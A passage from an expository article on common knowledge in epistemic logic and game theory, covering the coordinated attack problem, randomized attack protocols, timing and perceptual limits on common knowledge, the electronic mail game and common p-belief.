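The generals can reach any finite level of "everyone knows", because E^k p is true as soon as k messages have arrived, but no finite level is enough for them to attack. In the muddy children puzzle, by contrast, k levels are enough for k muddy children. Halpern and Moses remark that people often expect some finite level to be enough for any action that common knowledge makes possible, and the generals are a counterexample.

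The muddy children and the generals differ at the end of the chain. A single muddy child who knows that somebody is muddy can answer correctly whatever the others do, and the other children's conclusions build on hers. A general cannot safely attack alone, so neither attacks at the end of their chain, and as a result neither attacks at any later world.

### Is the infinite definition to blame?

Fischer and Immerman showed in 1986 that if every agent has only finitely many possible local states, as any real computer does, then common knowledge is equivalent to E^k for some sufficiently large k. Fagin and colleagues use this result to reject the explanation that the generals fail because common knowledge consists of infinitely many conditions, E p, E^2 p and so on, while only finitely many messages can arrive before dawn.

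In a chain of links between two points, each link belongs to an agent who has the same local state at both ends. If two links belong to the same agent in the same local state, a direct link from the start of the first to the end of the second can replace them and everything in between. A shortest chain therefore uses each local state of each agent at most once. If k is the total number of local states across all agents, every reachable point can be reached within k steps, so E^k p implies C p.

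Suppose the generals have time for only twelve messages before dawn. The chain now ends at world 12 and has fourteen worlds, including N. No two of them are more than thirteen steps apart, so C p is equivalent to E^13 p. If all twelve messages arrive, the generals reach E^12 p, one level short. With time for a thirteenth message, they could reach E^13 p, but the chain would also be one world longer, so they would need E^14 p.

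So in a finite system the generals lack a particular finite level of knowledge, for the same reason as before. Halpern and Moses trace the difficulty to timing. When a fact becomes common knowledge in a group, every member's local state has to change at that moment. If Ann's had stayed the same, the fact would already have been common knowledge a moment earlier, by the observation above. But when a messenger reaches Bob, only Bob's local state changes.

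### Accepting a small risk

Real generals might settle for a plan that very probably works. If each messenger independently had a one in ten chance of getting lost, Ann could send three at once and then attack regardless, while Bob attacked if at least one of them arrived. She would attack alone only one time in a thousand. Halpern and Moses regard such protocols as straightforward, given suitable assumptions about the probabilities. But Halpern points out in *A computer scientist looks at game theory* that in the situations the story represents, it is often very hard to say how likely a message is to arrive, for example when a network may be congested.

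*A Tradeoff Between Safety and Liveness for Randomized Coordinated Attack Protocols* (Varghese and Lynch, 1992) gives a method that needs no such estimate. The enemy may capture whichever messengers it would hurt the generals most to lose, but cannot read their messages. In each of R rounds, both generals send a messenger at the same time, and after the last round each decides whether to attack. Each general is either ready to attack at the start or not. If either is not ready, neither may attack. If both are ready and every message arrives, both must attack. In all other cases each may attack or not, provided that the chance of only one attacking is at most some small number ε.

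The method works as follows:

- Before the first round, Ann secretly picks a whole number k from 1 to R at random, and she includes it in all her messages.
- Each general keeps track of a level, which starts at 0. A general who hears that the other has reached level n moves up to level n + 1, unless already there or higher. The messages also report whether the sender is ready.
- After round R, a general attacks if he or she knows k, knows that both are ready, and has reached level k or higher.

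If every message arrives, both generals reach level R and are certain to attack. If none arrives, both stay at level 0 and neither attacks. If only some arrive, their levels never differ by more than one, because a general can reach level n only by hearing that the other has reached n − 1. Suppose R is 10 and the enemy stops the messengers when Bob has reached level 4 and Ann level 3. Both attack if k is 1, 2 or 3, and neither does if k is 5 or more. Bob attacks alone only if k is exactly 4, and the chance of that is one in ten. The enemy does not know k and can do no better by stopping the messengers at any other time. If the generals always used the same k, the enemy could let through just enough messages for only one of them to reach it.

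These levels measure nested knowledge. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that a general at level n ≥ 1 knows E^(n−1) of the facts about who is ready, but not E^n. The generals therefore use a finite level of "everyone knows" in place of common knowledge, and they choose the level at random so that the enemy cannot target it.

With R rounds, the chance of a lone attack is at most 1/R, so reducing it to one in a hundred takes a hundred rounds. Varghese and Lynch also proved that no protocol can reduce the chance below 1/(R + 1). Lehnherr and Rajsbaum raised that lower bound to 1/R, so no protocol can improve on this one.

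Their proof again follows a chain of runs in which one general or the other cannot tell each run from the next. Suppose both generals are ready and their protocol keeps the chance of a lone attack to at most ε. Then, for any pattern of deliveries, Ann's and Bob's chances of attacking differ by at most ε. If no message arrives, both chances are 0, because each general considers it possible that the other is not ready.

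Next, suppose only Ann's first message arrives. She has still received nothing, so her chance of attacking is still 0, and Bob's is at most ε. Bob cannot tell if his first message also reaches her, so his chance is still at most ε when it does. By symmetry, hers is then at most ε too. Similarly, each further round can raise both chances by at most another ε. After R complete rounds, both chances are at most Rε, but both generals must then attack for certain, so Rε is at least 1 and ε is at least 1/R.

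The lower bound on the risk of disagreement depends on the number of steps between the run in which a general certainly stays in camp and the run in which she certainly attacks. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum also consider a network in which at least one of the two messages is sure to arrive in every round. Each round then has three possible outcomes, so the chain triples in length with every round. By the same argument, the chance of disagreement after R rounds is at least some constant times 3^(−R), so the risk could be much smaller.

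## Can common knowledge be reached in practice?

The generals fail because a messenger may get lost. Suppose instead that every message arrives quickly, and that this is common knowledge. If Bob does not know when Ann sent a message, it still never becomes common knowledge, even after the longest possible delay has passed.

### A message that is sure to arrive

Ann sends Bob a message that reaches him either at once or exactly one second later. They share an accurate clock, but the message has no timestamp, Bob is not expecting it, and they have no other contact. Ann knows when she sent it but not when it arrived, and Bob knows when it arrived but not when she sent it.

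We can write each run as a pair, with the sending time first and the arrival time second, both in seconds after noon. In the actual run, (0,0), Ann sends the message at noon and it arrives at once. As in Consecutive Numbers, Ann cannot tell apart runs with the same first number, and Bob cannot tell apart runs with the same second number:

(0,0) –Ann– (0,1) –Bob– (1,1) –Ann– (1,2) –Bob– (2,2) …

(The chain also extends to earlier sending times, which do not matter here.)

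Let s be "Ann has sent the message". Half a second after noon, Ann cannot rule out (0,1), where Bob has received nothing yet, so K_a K_b s is false. It becomes true one second after noon, when the message has arrived in both runs that Ann considers possible. K_a K_b K_a K_b s is still false then, because the chain of possibilities continues to (1,2), where Bob is still waiting, and it becomes true only two seconds after noon.

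In general, s preceded by k repetitions of "Ann knows that Bob knows" first becomes true after k seconds. At any time, the chain also leads to runs in which Ann has not yet sent the message, so s never becomes common knowledge.

Fagin and colleagues point out that the argument works for any maximum delay ε, since each further level takes another ε. If ε is a nanosecond, Ann and Bob gain a billion levels every second but never reach common knowledge.

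Suppose Ann adds the words "sent at noon". Bob can then tell (0,1) from (1,1), so the chain breaks after its first link. One second after noon, the time is common knowledge because Ann and Bob share a clock, and so is the fact that any message sent at noon has arrived. At that moment, it becomes common knowledge that Ann sent the message.

The date is not enough if the clocks may disagree. Gonczarowski and Moses (2024), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, prove that if both the clocks and the delays are uncertain, Ann and Bob cannot create new common knowledge, even by sending dated messages back and forth for ever. They can work out how long a round trip takes, but not how that time divides between the two directions. If Ann's messages take one second and Bob's take two, Ann cannot tell this from the case where hers take two and his take one, although everything happens to Bob a second earlier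 in the first case than in the second.

### Common knowledge and simultaneous events

The dated message works because it lets Ann's and Bob's knowledge change at the same instant. To show that common knowledge always requires this, Fagin and colleagues define an event as *local* to an agent if her local state determines whether it is happening, so that she always knows whether it is. An *ensemble* assigns one local event to each member of a group, and it is *perfectly coordinated* if these events always happen at the same points. A handshake is an example, since Ann cannot be shaking Bob's hand unless he is shaking hers.

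They then prove two results:

- For any fact p, the events "Ann knows that p is common knowledge" and "Bob knows that p is common knowledge" are perfectly coordinated.
- Whenever the events of a perfectly coordinated ensemble are happening, it is common knowledge that they are happening.

The first result holds because C p implies K_a C p and K_b C p, and each of these implies C p by the truth axiom, so all three are true at exactly the same points. The second generalises the theorem that attacking generals must have common knowledge of their attack, and has the same proof.

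Real systems rarely allow such exact coordination. Fagin and colleagues say a system has *temporal imprecision* if, at every moment of every run, some agent cannot tell whether another is still in its current local state or already in its next one. More precisely, for every run r, time t and group of two or more agents, there is a point at which one member has the same local state as at (r, t) and another has the same local state as at (r, t + 1).

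In such a system, nothing can become common knowledge during a run. Suppose C p were false at (r, t) and true at (r, t + 1). Take the point where Ann has her local state from (r, t) and Bob has his from (r, t + 1). Ann always knows whether C p is true, so C p must be false at this point, as it is at (r, t). By the same reasoning about Bob, C p must also be true there, which is a contradiction.

If we measure time finely enough, almost every real situation has some temporal imprecision. The muddy children do not hear and understand their father at exactly the same instant, so his statement does not become common knowledge. Gonczarowski and Moses add that nothing said in an online meeting becomes common knowledge, because internet delays vary. Even a handshake does not make a deal common knowledge, because each person's nervous system takes a slightly different and uncertain amount of time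 to register it.

Yet people make agreements and follow conventions, which are supposed to require common knowledge. Economists have discussed this conflict since the 1980s, calling it the Halpern–Moses problem or paradox.

### Coarser time and looser coordination

Fagin and colleagues offer two solutions. The first is to measure time more coarsely. If we divide the muddy children puzzle into rounds, all the children hear the father in the same round and his statement becomes common knowledge. In a finer model, where each child takes between 8 and 10 milliseconds to hear and process each remark, his statement does not become common knowledge.

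Whether the coarse model is good enough depends on what we want the children to do. Suppose we want each child to say "yes" if she knows whether she is muddy and "no" otherwise. A child who sees k muddy foreheads can do this by answering "no" to the first k questions and "yes" after that. This works in both models, as long as no child hears another's answer before giving her own and the father waits for all the answers before asking again. The coarse model is therefore adequate for this purpose, but it would not be if we also wanted the children to answer at exactly the same instant.

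This shows when we can safely reason as if the children had common knowledge, but in the finer model they still lack it. The second approach is to find something weaker that they do have. People who do not need to act at exactly the same time do not need common knowledge in the original sense. Fagin and colleagues describe two weaker forms, which Halpern and Moses introduced. Each replaces "everyone knows" with a condition that lets the agents know at different times.

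| Form | Condition that replaces "everyone knows p" | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge, C p | E p: every agent knows p now | at the same time |
| ε-common knowledge, C^ε p | E^ε p: some interval of length ε contains the present, and every agent knows p at some time in it | within ε of each other |
| Eventual common knowledge, C^◇ p | E^◇ p: every agent knows p at some time in the run, past, present or future | all at some time, if any at all |

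The definitions have the same form as the fixed-point definition of common knowledge. C^ε p is the weakest solution X of X ↔ E^ε(p and X), and C^◇ p is the weakest solution X of X ↔ E^◇(p and X). For example, suppose all members of a group receive a message within ε of one another. Anyone who receives it knows that within ε everyone will have received it and will know this too. The sending of the message is then ε-common knowledge.

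These weaker forms are enough for many purposes. If messages always arrive within ε, Ann can attack as soon as she sends Bob the order, and Bob can attack when he receives it, so their attacks are at most ε apart. If messages always arrive but with no limit on the delay, the same plan guarantees that both attack eventually. If messages may get lost, as in the original story, the plan guarantees neither outcome.

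### What each agent knows at her own event

Gonczarowski and Moses think the usual definition of common knowledge is right for situations where knowledge does not change but too strict for situations where it does. In their main example, two generals, Ann and Bob, are in separate camps and want to attack a city together at sundown if conditions are good. Each must start preparing at least an hour before sundown, and both want to avoid preparing for an attack that never happens. Around noon, Ann finds out that conditions are good and sends an emissary to tell Bob. The emissary is sure to arrive, but the journey may take one to two hours. The generals have no accurate clocks and can recognise only sunrise, noon and sundown.

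The obvious plan is for Ann to start preparing when she sends the emissary, and for Bob to start when the emissary arrives. But by the usual definition, the fact that conditions are good does not become common knowledge before sundown, and by then it is too late to prepare.

The new definition concerns what Ann knows when she sends the emissary and what Bob knows when he receives him. For an event e that is local to agent i, let K_(i@e) p mean that e happens at some time in the run and that i knows p whenever e happens. Everyone knows p at their own event if K_(i@e) p holds for each agent i and the event e chosen for that agent. Common knowledge of p in the new sense requires that everyone knows p at their own event, that everyone knows this at their own event, and so on without end. In the example, Ann knows when she sends the emissary that Bob will know, when he receives him, that she knew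 conditions were good when she sent him, and so on.

We can check this with a version of the Induction Rule, which says that if a fact implies that everyone knows it at their own event, then it is common knowledge between them at those events. Let q be "at some time in this run, Ann sends an emissary to say that conditions are good". Ann knows q when she sends the emissary, and Bob knows q when the emissary arrives, which is sure to happen. So q is common knowledge in the new sense. Since Ann sends this message only if conditions are good, it is also common knowledge that they are good.

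The same definition resolves the timing argument. At any given time, the chain for Ann's one-second message leads to runs where she has not sent it yet. The new definition instead uses the moments in each run when she sends it and he receives it, whenever those are. Every run on the chain contains both moments, so it is common knowledge under this definition that she sends it.

Gonczarowski and Moses use the term *co-occurrence* for two events, such as sending and receiving a message, that either both happen or both fail to happen in any run. They prove that co-occurrence is exactly what is needed for sending a message to create common knowledge of its content. It allows any delay. In one of their examples, a pigeon takes seven or eight hours to deliver a note. In another, the letter in *Back to the Future Part II* arrives 70 years after Doc Brown sends it. Co-occurrence does not allow messages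 to get lost, because Ann could then send a message that Bob never received.

Co-occurrence is the same condition that Fagin and colleagues call eventual coordination, so the new notion is closer to eventual common knowledge than its name suggests. If p does not change during a run, p is eventual common knowledge exactly when there are events at which it is common knowledge in the new sense. The new definition also specifies when each agent can act on that knowledge.

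It also preserves several uses of the original notion. Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start with the same probabilities, they cannot have common knowledge that they now assign different probabilities to the same fact. Gonczarowski and Moses prove the corresponding theorem for their notion, provided that the fact does not change during the run. If it could change, Ann might be certain on Monday, when she sends a message, that it is raining today, and Bob might be certain on Tuesday, when he receives it, that it is not, without any disagreement.

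They also consider a family of games in which a failed attack is infinitely bad. In each, the generals do best by attacking exactly when it is common knowledge, in the new sense, that conditions are good and that both generals' events come early enough. In one game, Ann must commit by period 49, but her message takes at least 50 periods to arrive, so she commits to the attack before Bob knows anything about it.

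Even with the new notion, agents need a common signal to act at exactly the same time. The generals can start preparing at different times, but they can attack together only because both can see the sun go down.

### A sailboat in plain view

So far, the difficulty has been that agents learn things at different times. Lederman (2017), in *Uncommon Knowledge*, argues that common knowledge also fails because agents cannot be sure how things look to each other. In his example, two ideal reasoners, again called Ann and Bob, are on a game show. The hosts show them a toy sailboat with a mast 100 cm tall and then replace it with another chosen at random. If the new mast is taller and both press a button, each wins $1,000. Anyone who presses alone, or when the mast is not taller, loses $100. The new mast is 300 cm tall, and Ann and Bob have a clear view of it and of each other's faces.

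It seems completely public that the new mast is taller than 100 cm. Lederman argues against the theory that if people are ideal reasoners, and this is public among them, then whatever is public among them is common knowledge.

People do not judge heights exactly. Lederman supposes that when two heights differ by 3%, people can tell which is greater 80% of the time, which is roughly in line with experiments. Being right 80% of the time is not enough for knowledge. So if the mast looks 300 cm tall to Ann, then for all she knows it looks 3% shorter, or 291 cm, to Bob. If it does look 291 cm tall to Bob, then for all he knows it looks about 282 cm tall to Ann:

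300 (Ann) → 291 (Bob) → 282 (Ann) → 274 (Bob) → …

The hosts have publicly explained these facts about perception. According to the theory, this makes them common knowledge, so we can continue the chain as long as we like. After 37 steps, the apparent height is 300 × 0.97^37, or about 97 cm. For all an agent knows, the mast is as tall as it looks, so one more step takes us from its apparent height to its actual height. Hence E^38 of "the mast is taller than 100 cm" is false. That fact is public but not common knowledge, so the theory is wrong.

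The argument does not require Ann to be uncertain about her own mental state. Lederman gives a Kripke model in which the argument's premises hold and an agent who knows something always knows that she knows it. Each step relies only on one agent's ignorance of how the mast looks to the other.

For this reason, asking what each agent knows at her own event does not help. The natural events, "the mast looks taller than 100 cm to Ann" and "the mast looks taller than 100 cm to Bob", do not always occur together, because a mast that looks slightly taller than 100 cm to one of them may look slightly shorter than 100 cm to the other.

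Lederman extends the argument to facts that do not seem to be matters of degree. By varying width, curvature and height together, we can reach a world where the boat is only a large piece of canvas on a pole. By gradually distorting Ann's appearance, we can reach one where Bob is looking at a rock. Since rocks know nothing, Ann and Bob would then have no common knowledge of anything.

The sailboat argument is strongest as a counterexample to the theory about public facts, because one possible case is enough to refute that theory. To extend the argument to the claim that nobody ever has common knowledge, Lederman has to assume that people have public information about the size of every relevant variation in perception. He concedes that they rarely do, if ever, so he presents the claim as a hypothesis worth exploring.

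If the hypothesis is true, we need another explanation of why Ann and Bob would press their buttons. Lederman's explanation is that Ann only needs to know that Bob will press his, which she can know from experience. When people can all see that some pattern of actions is best for everyone, they usually do their part. For example, two people walking towards each other step aside without working out what each knows about the other's knowledge.

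### Common knowledge from a shared situation

David Lewis had a different account of how people can treat a fact as public without checking each level of knowledge. He started from a state of affairs that they share, such as standing together in front of the boat. Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, use a version of his account by Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden. A state of affairs A is a basis for common knowledge of p if:

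- when A holds, everyone has reason to believe that it holds;
- anyone with reason to believe that A holds also has reason to believe that the others have reason to believe it;
- anyone with reason to believe that A holds has reason to believe p;
- everyone has reason to believe that the others would draw the same conclusions from A.

If A holds, Ann has reason to believe that Bob has reason to believe A. Since Bob would draw the same conclusions from A as she does, she has reason to believe that he has reason to believe p. She draws this conclusion from A too, so she has reason to believe that Bob draws the corresponding conclusion about her. Repeating the argument gives reasons to believe p at every level. Cranefield, Srivathsan and Pitt base a practical method for software agents on Lewis's conditions in *Inferring Lewisian Common Knowledge Using Theory of Mind Reasoning*.

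Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall applied a similar idea to conversation in 1981. If two people sit at the same café table, their presence together is a basis for common knowledge that they have met. People can also rely on a shared background. Two strangers who learn that they both grew up in Chicago can take it for granted that they both know the city.

For *knowledge* at every level, however, both people must always recognise the shared situation when it holds. According to both earlier arguments, no situation meets this condition. Ann may notice Bob at the café table slightly before he notices her, and in the sailboat case neither person can be sure how things look to the other.

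Bozdag and Roy reply that Lewis's account concerns reasons to believe, which are weaker than knowledge. Ann has reason to believe that the mast is about 300 cm tall, even though she cannot rule out 291 cm. She also has reason to believe that if it is 291 cm tall, Bob has reason to believe that it is between 282 and 300 cm. But she has no reason to believe that it is 291 cm tall, so she cannot draw the conclusion about Bob or take the next step in the argument. Ann and Bob can therefore have reasons at every level to believe that the mast is taller than 100 cm, although they do not have common knowledge of it.

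This explains how the mast's height can be public without contradicting Lederman. Bozdag and Roy say that their argument can even be read as support for his conclusion. However, they assume that the shared view of the stage meets Lewis's conditions. Their reply also requires that someone can have a reason to believe something while leaving its opposite open. Lederman extends his argument to justified belief, and if ideal reasoners turned all their reasons into beliefs that rule out every alternative, the same chain would threaten those beliefs.

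### Common belief by default

In *Common Knowledge, Common Attitudes, and Social Reasoning*, Thomason (2021) defends beliefs of this kind. He argues that people's decisions depend on what they believe rather than on what they know. Believing something in this practical sense means taking it for granted when making a particular decision. For example, someone planning her day assumes that her car will start, without calculating the probability that it won't.

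Such beliefs can depend on what is at stake. Thomason normally believes that his accountant has received an email he sent her. When he realises that he will have to pay a large fine if she has not received it, he stops believing that she has and asks her to confirm. If he then learns that the deadline has been extended, he believes it again, though he has no new evidence that the email arrived.

Thomason uses defaults to explain how such beliefs become common. If Ann tells Bob, "I'll be at home this afternoon," she assumes that he has heard and understood her unless something suggests otherwise. Each further level could fail for a new reason. For example, Bob might have heard her without realising that she knew he had. Under Thomason's rule, an agent who supposes p also supposes that the others suppose p, unless something suggests that the case is abnormal. Applying the rule at every level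 leads her to suppose that p is a common supposition, without examining each possible abnormality.

Thomason's weaker objection is that Lederman's argument resembles the sorites paradox, in which small steps that each seem harmless lead to an absurd conclusion. For example, if a mast that looks a certain height to Ann must also look very slightly taller to her, we can conclude that it looks any height at all. But every step in that example concerns how the mast looks to one person, whereas each of Lederman's steps adds another "for all she knows". Lederman's model also shows that his premises are consistent with each other.

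A referee gave Thomason a version of the problem without any vague or continuous quantities. It is essentially Consecutive Numbers before anyone speaks, where no upper limit on the numbers, however high, is common knowledge. Thomason accepts that this is not a sorites paradox, but suggests that Ann and Bob might still come to believe it is commonly believed that neither number is above 10, perhaps because 10 is a salient number or because they jump to a conclusion.

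His account is more convincing for the sailboat. With a mast three times as tall as the test, Ann has no practical reason to consider a long chain of possible misperceptions, and she can reasonably take for granted that Bob won't either. But this common belief lasts only as long as both of them are willing to ignore those possibilities. If the penalty for pressing alone were ruin instead of $100, Ann might no longer take Bob's view of the mast for granted, even though the mast would look just as tall to her.

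## Is it irrational to act without common knowledge?

In the sailboat game, Ann and Bob each risk $100 for a chance to win $1,000, and they would be foolish to insist on certainty. The two generals never attack because they do insist on it. If they instead weigh the danger of attacking alone against the benefit of attacking together, a single message can be enough for them to attack.

### Attacking after one message

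Suppose conditions for an attack are equally likely to be good or bad. Ann finds out which, but Bob does not. If they are good, she sends him one message to say that they are good and that she will attack at dawn. The message has a 1% chance of getting lost. If both attack in good conditions, each gains 1. A general who attacks alone, or in bad conditions, loses 2. A general who holds back gets 0.

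When conditions are good and the other general attacks with probability q, the expected payoff of attacking is q − 2(1 − q), which is positive if q is above 2/3.

Suppose Ann attacks whenever conditions are good and Bob attacks whenever he receives her message. If the message reaches Bob, he is certain that Ann will attack, so he gains 1 by joining her. If he hears nothing, conditions are about 99% likely to be bad, so he does better to hold back. When conditions are good, Ann expects 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97 from attacking. Neither can do better by departing from this plan while the other follows it, so the plan is an equilibrium.

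Never attacking is also an equilibrium, so the generals need a way to tell which of the two they are in. Ann has told Bob what she will do, and she has no motive to mislead him, since she gains nothing if he attacks alone. Bob only has to think it more than two-thirds likely that she means what she says.

This is consistent with the impossibility theorem for the generals, because Ann attacks alone once in every hundred times that conditions are good. She also attacks without knowing that Bob knows her plan, so she lacks even the second level of "everyone knows".

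*Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) compares the one-message plan with one in which Ann waits for Bob's confirmation before attacking. If she waits, and Bob attacks as soon as he has her message, he attacks alone whenever his confirmation gets lost. When conditions are good, waiting lowers the chance of a lone attack from 1% to 0.99%, but it also lowers the chance of a joint attack from 99% to about 98%. The one-message plan therefore has the higher expected payoff. If the payoff from a lone attack is −M instead of −2, Ann is willing to follow the one-message plan as long as the chance of losing the message is below 1/(M + 1). If M is 1,000, she would need a messenger who fails less than once in 1,001 journeys.

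### The electronic mail game

Ariel Rubinstein published the electronic mail game in 1989. His players sit at computers that automatically acknowledge every message. *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman 2017) uses a later version with the payoffs above. The table lists Ann's payoff first.

| | Bob holds back | Bob attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ann holds back | 0, 0 | 0, −2 |
| Ann attacks | −2, 0 | 1, 1 in good conditions; −2, −2 in bad |

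(With Rubinstein's own payoffs, there is also an equilibrium in which both players take the riskier action whatever messages they receive. The later version removes it.)

If conditions are good, Ann's computer sends a message to Bob's. Whenever either computer receives a message, it sends one back. Each message independently gets lost with probability ε, so the exchange is certain to end eventually. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer has sent and decides whether to attack.

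| Messages sent (Ann, Bob) | Conditions | Message lost | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | bad | none | 1/2 |
| (1,0) | good | Ann's first | ε/2 |
| (1,1) | good | Bob's first | (1 − ε)ε/2 |
| (2,1) | good | Ann's second | (1 − ε)²ε/2 |
| (2,2) | good | Bob's second | (1 − ε)³ε/2 |

The table continues in the same way for ever. These worlds form the same chain as the generals' messengers did:

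(0,0) –Bob– (1,0) –Ann– (1,1) –Bob– (2,1) –Ann– (2,2) …

Suppose Ann's computer has sent n messages, where n is at least 1. Either the last of them got lost, or it arrived and Bob's reply got lost. Let c be the probability that conditions are good and all the earlier messages arrived. Then the first possibility has probability cε and the second has probability c(1 − ε)ε. Given what Ann sees, the probability that her own last message got lost is

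cε / (cε + c(1 − ε)ε) = 1/(2 − ε).

This probability is always more than one half, and is about 50.25% if 1% of messages get lost. The same calculation applies to Bob once his computer has sent a message.

We can now work along the chain, with ε = 0.01:

- If Ann's computer has sent nothing, conditions are bad and she holds back.
- If Bob's computer has sent nothing, conditions are bad with probability 1/(1 + ε), or about 99%. Attacking would pay him at most −1.97 on average, so he holds back.
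- If Ann's computer has sent one message, there is a 50.25% chance that it got lost. In that case Bob's computer has sent nothing and he holds back. Even if he were sure to attack otherwise, attacking would pay her about −0.51, so she holds back.
- If Bob's computer has sent one message, there is a 50.25% chance that it got lost. In that case Ann's computer has sent only one and she holds back, so he does too.

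Every later step is like the last two. A player needs the other to attack with a probability of at least 2/3, but the argument has already shown that the other holds back in the more likely of two cases. Both players therefore hold back however many messages they send. Rubinstein proved that no other strategy is *rationalizable*, meaning consistent with common certainty that both players are rational. (Someone is certain of a thing if they give it probability 1, and a rational player here is one who maximises expected payoff.)

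After a hundred messages each, both players are certain that conditions are good, certain that the other is certain of it, and so on through many levels. Yet each is also certain that the other will hold back, a result that Rubinstein himself found hard to accept.

### Why the replies do harm

With the one-message plan, Ann makes her decision knowing only that 99% of messages arrive. In the electronic mail game, she also learns whether a reply has come back. The exchange stops only when a message gets lost, so Ann's last message always goes unanswered. The missing reply raises the probability that her own message got lost from 1% to just over 50%. Better equipment does not help, because even if only one message in a million got lost, a missing reply would still make it slightly more likely than not that her message was lost rather than the reply.

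The result therefore depends on there being no fixed limit on the number of replies. Suppose the computers stop after Ann's message and one reply from Bob. Bob does not expect an answer to his reply, so he learns nothing from silence and can be 99% sure that his reply arrived. It is then an equilibrium for Bob to attack if he has received Ann's message, and for Ann to attack if she has received his reply. Rubinstein noticed that a limit on the number of messages has this effect. Lederman (2017) points out in *Common Knowledge* that everyday communication always has such a limit.

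Morris and Shin identify two other features that the argument needs. First, the players decide after seeing the messages. If the generals could commit beforehand to the one-message plan, they would, and Ann would attack even without a reply. Second, a general who holds back loses nothing when the other attacks alone. Suppose instead that both generals lose 2 when only one attacks. If Ann gets no reply, she still expects to lose about 0.51 by attacking, but she would expect to lose about 0.99 by holding back, because Bob may have received her message and be about to attack without her. So she attacks, and Bob can count on her to attack whenever he receives her message.

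With shared losses, the choice of message system matters much less. Morris and Shin show that if conditions are bad with probability δ, every system has an equilibrium in which both attack with probability at least 1 − 3δ, which is 97% when δ is 1%. They conclude that programmers, whose machines follow the rules they are given, can coordinate more easily than people who each pursue their own interests.

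The same contrast appears with a message that is sure to arrive, either at once or a second later. Generals who simply obey orders can still attack within a second of each other. Suppose instead that each general gains 1 for every second of joint attack and loses 2 for every second of attacking alone, that the two delays are equally likely, and that the generals share no clock. If Bob plans to attack y seconds after receiving the message, Ann does not want to start until y + 1 seconds after sending it, because before then there is at least an even chance that he is still waiting. If Ann plans to attack x seconds after sending it, Bob, by similar reasoning, does not want to start until x seconds after receiving it. So x must equal y + 1 and y must equal x, which is impossible, and the only equilibrium is one in which nobody ever attacks.

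Morris and Shin call the generals "exceptionally foolish" to use a messaging system like the one in the electronic mail game, but people cannot always choose how they receive information. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that the same unravelling occurs in a much more ordinary situation, when two players each get a slightly inaccurate reading of the payoffs. Morris (2002), in *Faulty Communication*, finds that the result also holds with more realistic message timing and in larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once.

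### Common p-belief

The players reach far more levels of "everyone knows" with a hundred messages than with one, yet they can attack only in the one-message case. We therefore need a different measure of how close they are to common knowledge, and Monderer and Samet (1989) supplied one in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*.

An agent *p-believes* a statement if, given her information, its probability is at least p. A statement is *common p-belief* if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on. As with common knowledge, an equivalent definition avoids the endless list. An event is *p-evident* if everyone p-believes it whenever it happens. A statement is common p-belief at a world if some p-evident event happens there, and everyone p-believes the statement whenever that event happens. If p is 1 and every world has a positive probability,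 common p-belief is the same as common knowledge.

In the single-message case, whenever Ann's message arrives, Bob is certain that it has arrived and Ann gives this a probability of 99%, so the event "Ann's message has arrived" is 0.99-evident. Both are also certain that conditions are good. They therefore have common 0.99-belief that conditions are good, although Ann does not know that Bob knows this.

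In the electronic mail game, it is never common p-belief that conditions are good, for any p of one half or more. Both players p-believe it only if Bob has received a message, which is true from (1,1) onwards. At (1,1), however, Ann thinks the probability that he has received one is less than one half, so both p-believe that both p-believe it only from (2,1) onwards. Each further level of belief rules out the next world in the chain, so no world satisfies every level.

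| | One message, which arrives | Automatic replies, ten of which arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of "everyone knows" that conditions are good | 1 | 10 |
| Probability that an unanswered sender gives to her last message having arrived | 99% | 49.75% |
| Common p-belief that conditions are good | yes, for p up to 0.99 | no, for any p of 1/2 or more |
| Can both attack in equilibrium? | yes | no |

Common p-belief depends on the probabilities at each step between the actual world and the end of the chain. At every step of the longer chain, one player thinks the world nearer the end is more likely than not to be the actual one.

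Monderer and Samet connected this measure to equilibrium. Suppose a combination of actions would be a *strict* equilibrium if everyone knew the payoffs for certain, meaning that each player would do worse by changing only their own action. Then for some p below 1, there is an equilibrium in which the players choose those actions whenever the payoffs are common p-belief. If the payoffs are very likely to be common p-belief for values of p close to 1, the players behave almost exactly as they would with common knowledge.

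Oyama (2015), in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, gives a short proof, which we apply to the generals with p = 2/3. Let F be the event that good conditions are common 2/3-belief, and let each general attack exactly when they assign F a probability of at least 2/3. F is 2/3-evident, so both generals attack whenever F happens. A general who attacks therefore assigns a probability of at least 2/3 to the other attacking too, which is enough to make attacking worthwhile.

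The condition is also necessary. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris 1999) proves that in games of this kind, no strategy that survives the step-by-step elimination of bad choices takes the risky action where the condition fails. The generals' plan therefore works only if good conditions can be common 2/3-belief, which never happens in the electronic mail game.

Morris also shows that players can lose common p-belief by learning more. If Ann looked only at whether conditions were good, and Bob only at whether he had received any message, the electronic mail game would turn back into the one-message game. Morris calls an event *weak common p-belief* if the players could achieve common p-belief of it by ignoring some of their information. This condition is much easier to meet, but it does not help Ann once she sees that no reply came, unless she has committed in advance to ignoring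 whether one does.

The wording of the definition matters more for belief than for knowledge. It requires each agent to p-believe the joint statement that *both* p-believe something. A looser condition requires only that Ann p-believes that Bob p-believes it, that she p-believes that he p-believes that she does, and so on, and the same for Bob. The two versions are equivalent for knowledge, because someone who knows each of several things knows them all together, but they differ for p-belief, because someone can be 90% sure of each of two things and less than 90% sure that both are true. In one of Morris's examples, with six equally likely worlds, an event satisfies the looser condition at one world for p = 0.6 but is not common 0.6-belief at any world. The gap can be much larger, though perhaps only in enormous models. Morris describes an event that very probably satisfies the looser condition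 for p = 0.999 but is never common 0.501-belief, using a model with about 5 × 10^13213 worlds.

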